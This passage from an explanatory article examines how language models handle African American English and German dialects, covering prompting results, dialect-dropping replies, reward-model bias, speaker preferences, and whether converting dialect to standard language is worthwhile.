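- Dialect recognition: the prompt explicitly addresses the dialect.
- Readability: the prompt asks for clear explanations.
- Combination: the prompt combines elements of several of these.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-4: standard / AAE | Gap | Closure | GPT-3.5: standard / AAE | Gap | Closure |
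|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5 / 71.8 | 10.7 | | 66.2 / 59.4 | 6.8 | |
| Expert teacher | 83.8 / 75.9 | 7.9 | 26% | 67.8 / 62.9 | 4.9 | 28% |
| Cultural context | 81.9 / 74.5 | 7.4 | 31% | 65.9 / 61.2 | 4.7 | 31% |
| Dialect recognition | 81.7 / 74.8 | 6.9 | 36% | 65.7 / 61.4 | 4.3 | 37% |
| Readability | 82.3 / 72.4 | 9.9 | 7% | 66.0 / 59.8 | 6.2 | 9% |
| Combination | 83.6 / 78.8 | 4.8 | 55% | 67.1 / 64.2 | 2.9 | 57% |

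For both models, dialect recognition closes more of the gap between AAE and standard English than the expert-teacher prompt does, but users get better answers with the expert prompt. With GPT-4, the expert prompt raised the AAE score by 4.1 points and the standard score by 1.3, while dialect recognition raised the AAE score by 3.0 and lowered the standard score by 0.8. About a fifth of the gap that dialect recognition closed therefore came from worse answers to standard questions. Dialect recognition improves GPT-4's overall score only if more than 21% of messages are in AAE. The losses on standard English are small enough to be due to chance, but there is little reason to accept them when the expert prompt helps both groups more.

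The combined prompt is the best of the five. It raised GPT-4's AAE score by 7 points and didn't lower its standard score. But the AAE score was still 3.7 points below the original standard score.

These prompts do better than a converter on the second test, because the model reads the AAE itself and answers more questions correctly. They seem to bring out an ability the model already had rather than teach it a new one, much as telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on ReDial's planning problems. The best single prompt doesn't mention dialect. Both models are old, and some of the original gap may come from questions whose meaning changed when they were converted into AAE.

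Zhou and colleagues also compared the readability of the models' explanations. GPT-4's explanations scored 40.5 for standard questions and 48.5 for AAE ones (higher scores mean easier text). The researchers suspect that GPT-4 oversimplified its explanations for AAE questions. The readability prompt reduced the gap from 8.0 points to 2.7, mostly by making those explanations harder to read. This change is an improvement only if AAE speakers want more complex explanations, which the study doesn't show.

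### Replies that drop the dialect

Assistants often standardize their replies without being told to. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English. They chose ten typical features of each variety and counted them in the messages and the replies. The replies contained 78% as many of these features as the messages for standard American English, 72% for standard British English, 16% for Indian English, 3% for African American English and 2% for Jamaican English. Even British spelling mostly disappeared, occurring in 45% of the standard British messages but about 5% of the replies.

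A reply can be good without using the writer's dialect, so these figures alone don't show that the replies were bad. Fleisig and colleagues therefore asked native speakers of each variety to rate them. The speakers rated replies to the other eight varieties as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than replies to the two standard varieties. They also rated them as showing 9% less understanding of the message, but as 10% more respectful. AAE speakers, however, did not find the replies more stereotyping. The messages and raters differed between varieties, so this comparison is weaker than one between matched versions of the same message.

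Imitating the user's dialect can make replies worse. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, speakers of the eight varieties rated its replies as 10% more stereotyping and as showing 6% less understanding. They rated GPT-4's imitations as showing more understanding than GPT-3.5's, but also as 14% more stereotyping. One Nigerian speaker was glad that the model was almost responding "like people like me". An AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing AAE, and a Singaporean found one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy". These reactions suggest that a poor imitation can be worse than a reply in the standard language, though newer models may imitate dialects better.

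Training can also push replies towards the standard variety. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models score matched texts in AAE and standard English. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4% lower on average for AAE, and they frequently gave the AAE version the lower score. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to avoid AAE even with users who would like it.

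Dialect speakers have different preferences about the language an assistant understands and the language it replies in. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), a survey of people who speak German dialects, 71% favoured virtual assistants that can respond to dialect input and 20% opposed them, while 48% favoured assistants that reply in dialect. Preferences about replies can also differ between text and speech. *Finding A Voice* (2025) asked speakers of African American English (AAE) to evaluate chatbots that used AAE and chatbots that used standard English. The AAE text chatbots did poorly, but participants favoured spoken ones with an African American voice and subtle AAE features.

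Replying in the standard language is therefore a reasonable default in text, if the assistant has understood the message and doesn't talk down to the writer. It shouldn't be the only choice, because nearly half of the German respondents wanted something else. Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should be able to choose a reply in their own variety.

### The argument against conversion

The case against converting dialect has three premises and a conclusion:

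1. Dialect is not error, so there is nothing to correct.
2. Conversion loses meaning and hides part of the writer's identity.
3. Conversion leaves the model as bad at dialect as it was before.
4. Developers should therefore teach models dialect instead of converting it.

The first premise is true, and it matters most when users see the changes. Several respondents in the German survey opposed spellcheckers because they want their writing to show exactly how people speak where they live. But translating a text doesn't imply that it contains mistakes. A system can treat dialect as correct and still make a standard copy for the model, as long as it never shows that copy to the writer as a correction. A converter may also save people work if the assistant can't handle dialect, because they would otherwise have to convert their own messages. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) describes research in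 which AAE speakers were frustrated that they often had to adapt their speech before language technology understood them.

The second premise is true of many conversions. The Greek converter removed most signs of where a proverb came from, and Ta and colleagues found that their converter sometimes replaced specialised terms with common ones. But a model that misreads dialect also loses meaning, as in the example of the wife who doesn't know you. A converter's losses should therefore be compared with what the model would lose without it, and by that comparison the Vietnamese translations were better with the converter. Giving the model both the original and the converted text could prevent some of the remaining losses.

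Hiding the writer's identity can even protect them. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) compared sentences in seven German dialects with their standard versions. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and the same bias affected its decisions. If such a model ranked job applications, converting them all to standard German could make the ranking fairer. However, the model would still be biased, and applicants would be protected only as long as their dialect stayed hidden. Giving the model both versions would remove this protection.

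Bui and colleagues found that labelling someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than dialect text did. A converter should therefore not add a note such as "translated from Bavarian". Prompts that state the user's dialect or race may carry the same risk. Zhou and colleagues did not test for it, because they compared their prompts only on accuracy and readability.

The third premise is true by definition, but a converter is cheap and can help right away. Ta and colleagues paid their annotators 1,000 dong (about four US cents) per sentence pair, or roughly $520 in total. Their converter improved six translation systems without changing the systems themselves. A developer who uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it on dialect but can put a converter in front of it. The Greek method costs even less because it needs only a few rules and examples for each group of dialects.

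Converting dialect to the standard language can make sense for a developer who needs better answers now and has tested the converter on real messages from the people it is meant to help. The case for a model that understands dialect directly is more convincing as a long-term aim. Conversion requires new rules, examples or sentence pairs for every dialect and an extra step for every message, and words the converter doesn't know remain a problem. A model that understood the dialect would avoid all of this, and its users could still choose replies in the standard language if they preferred them.
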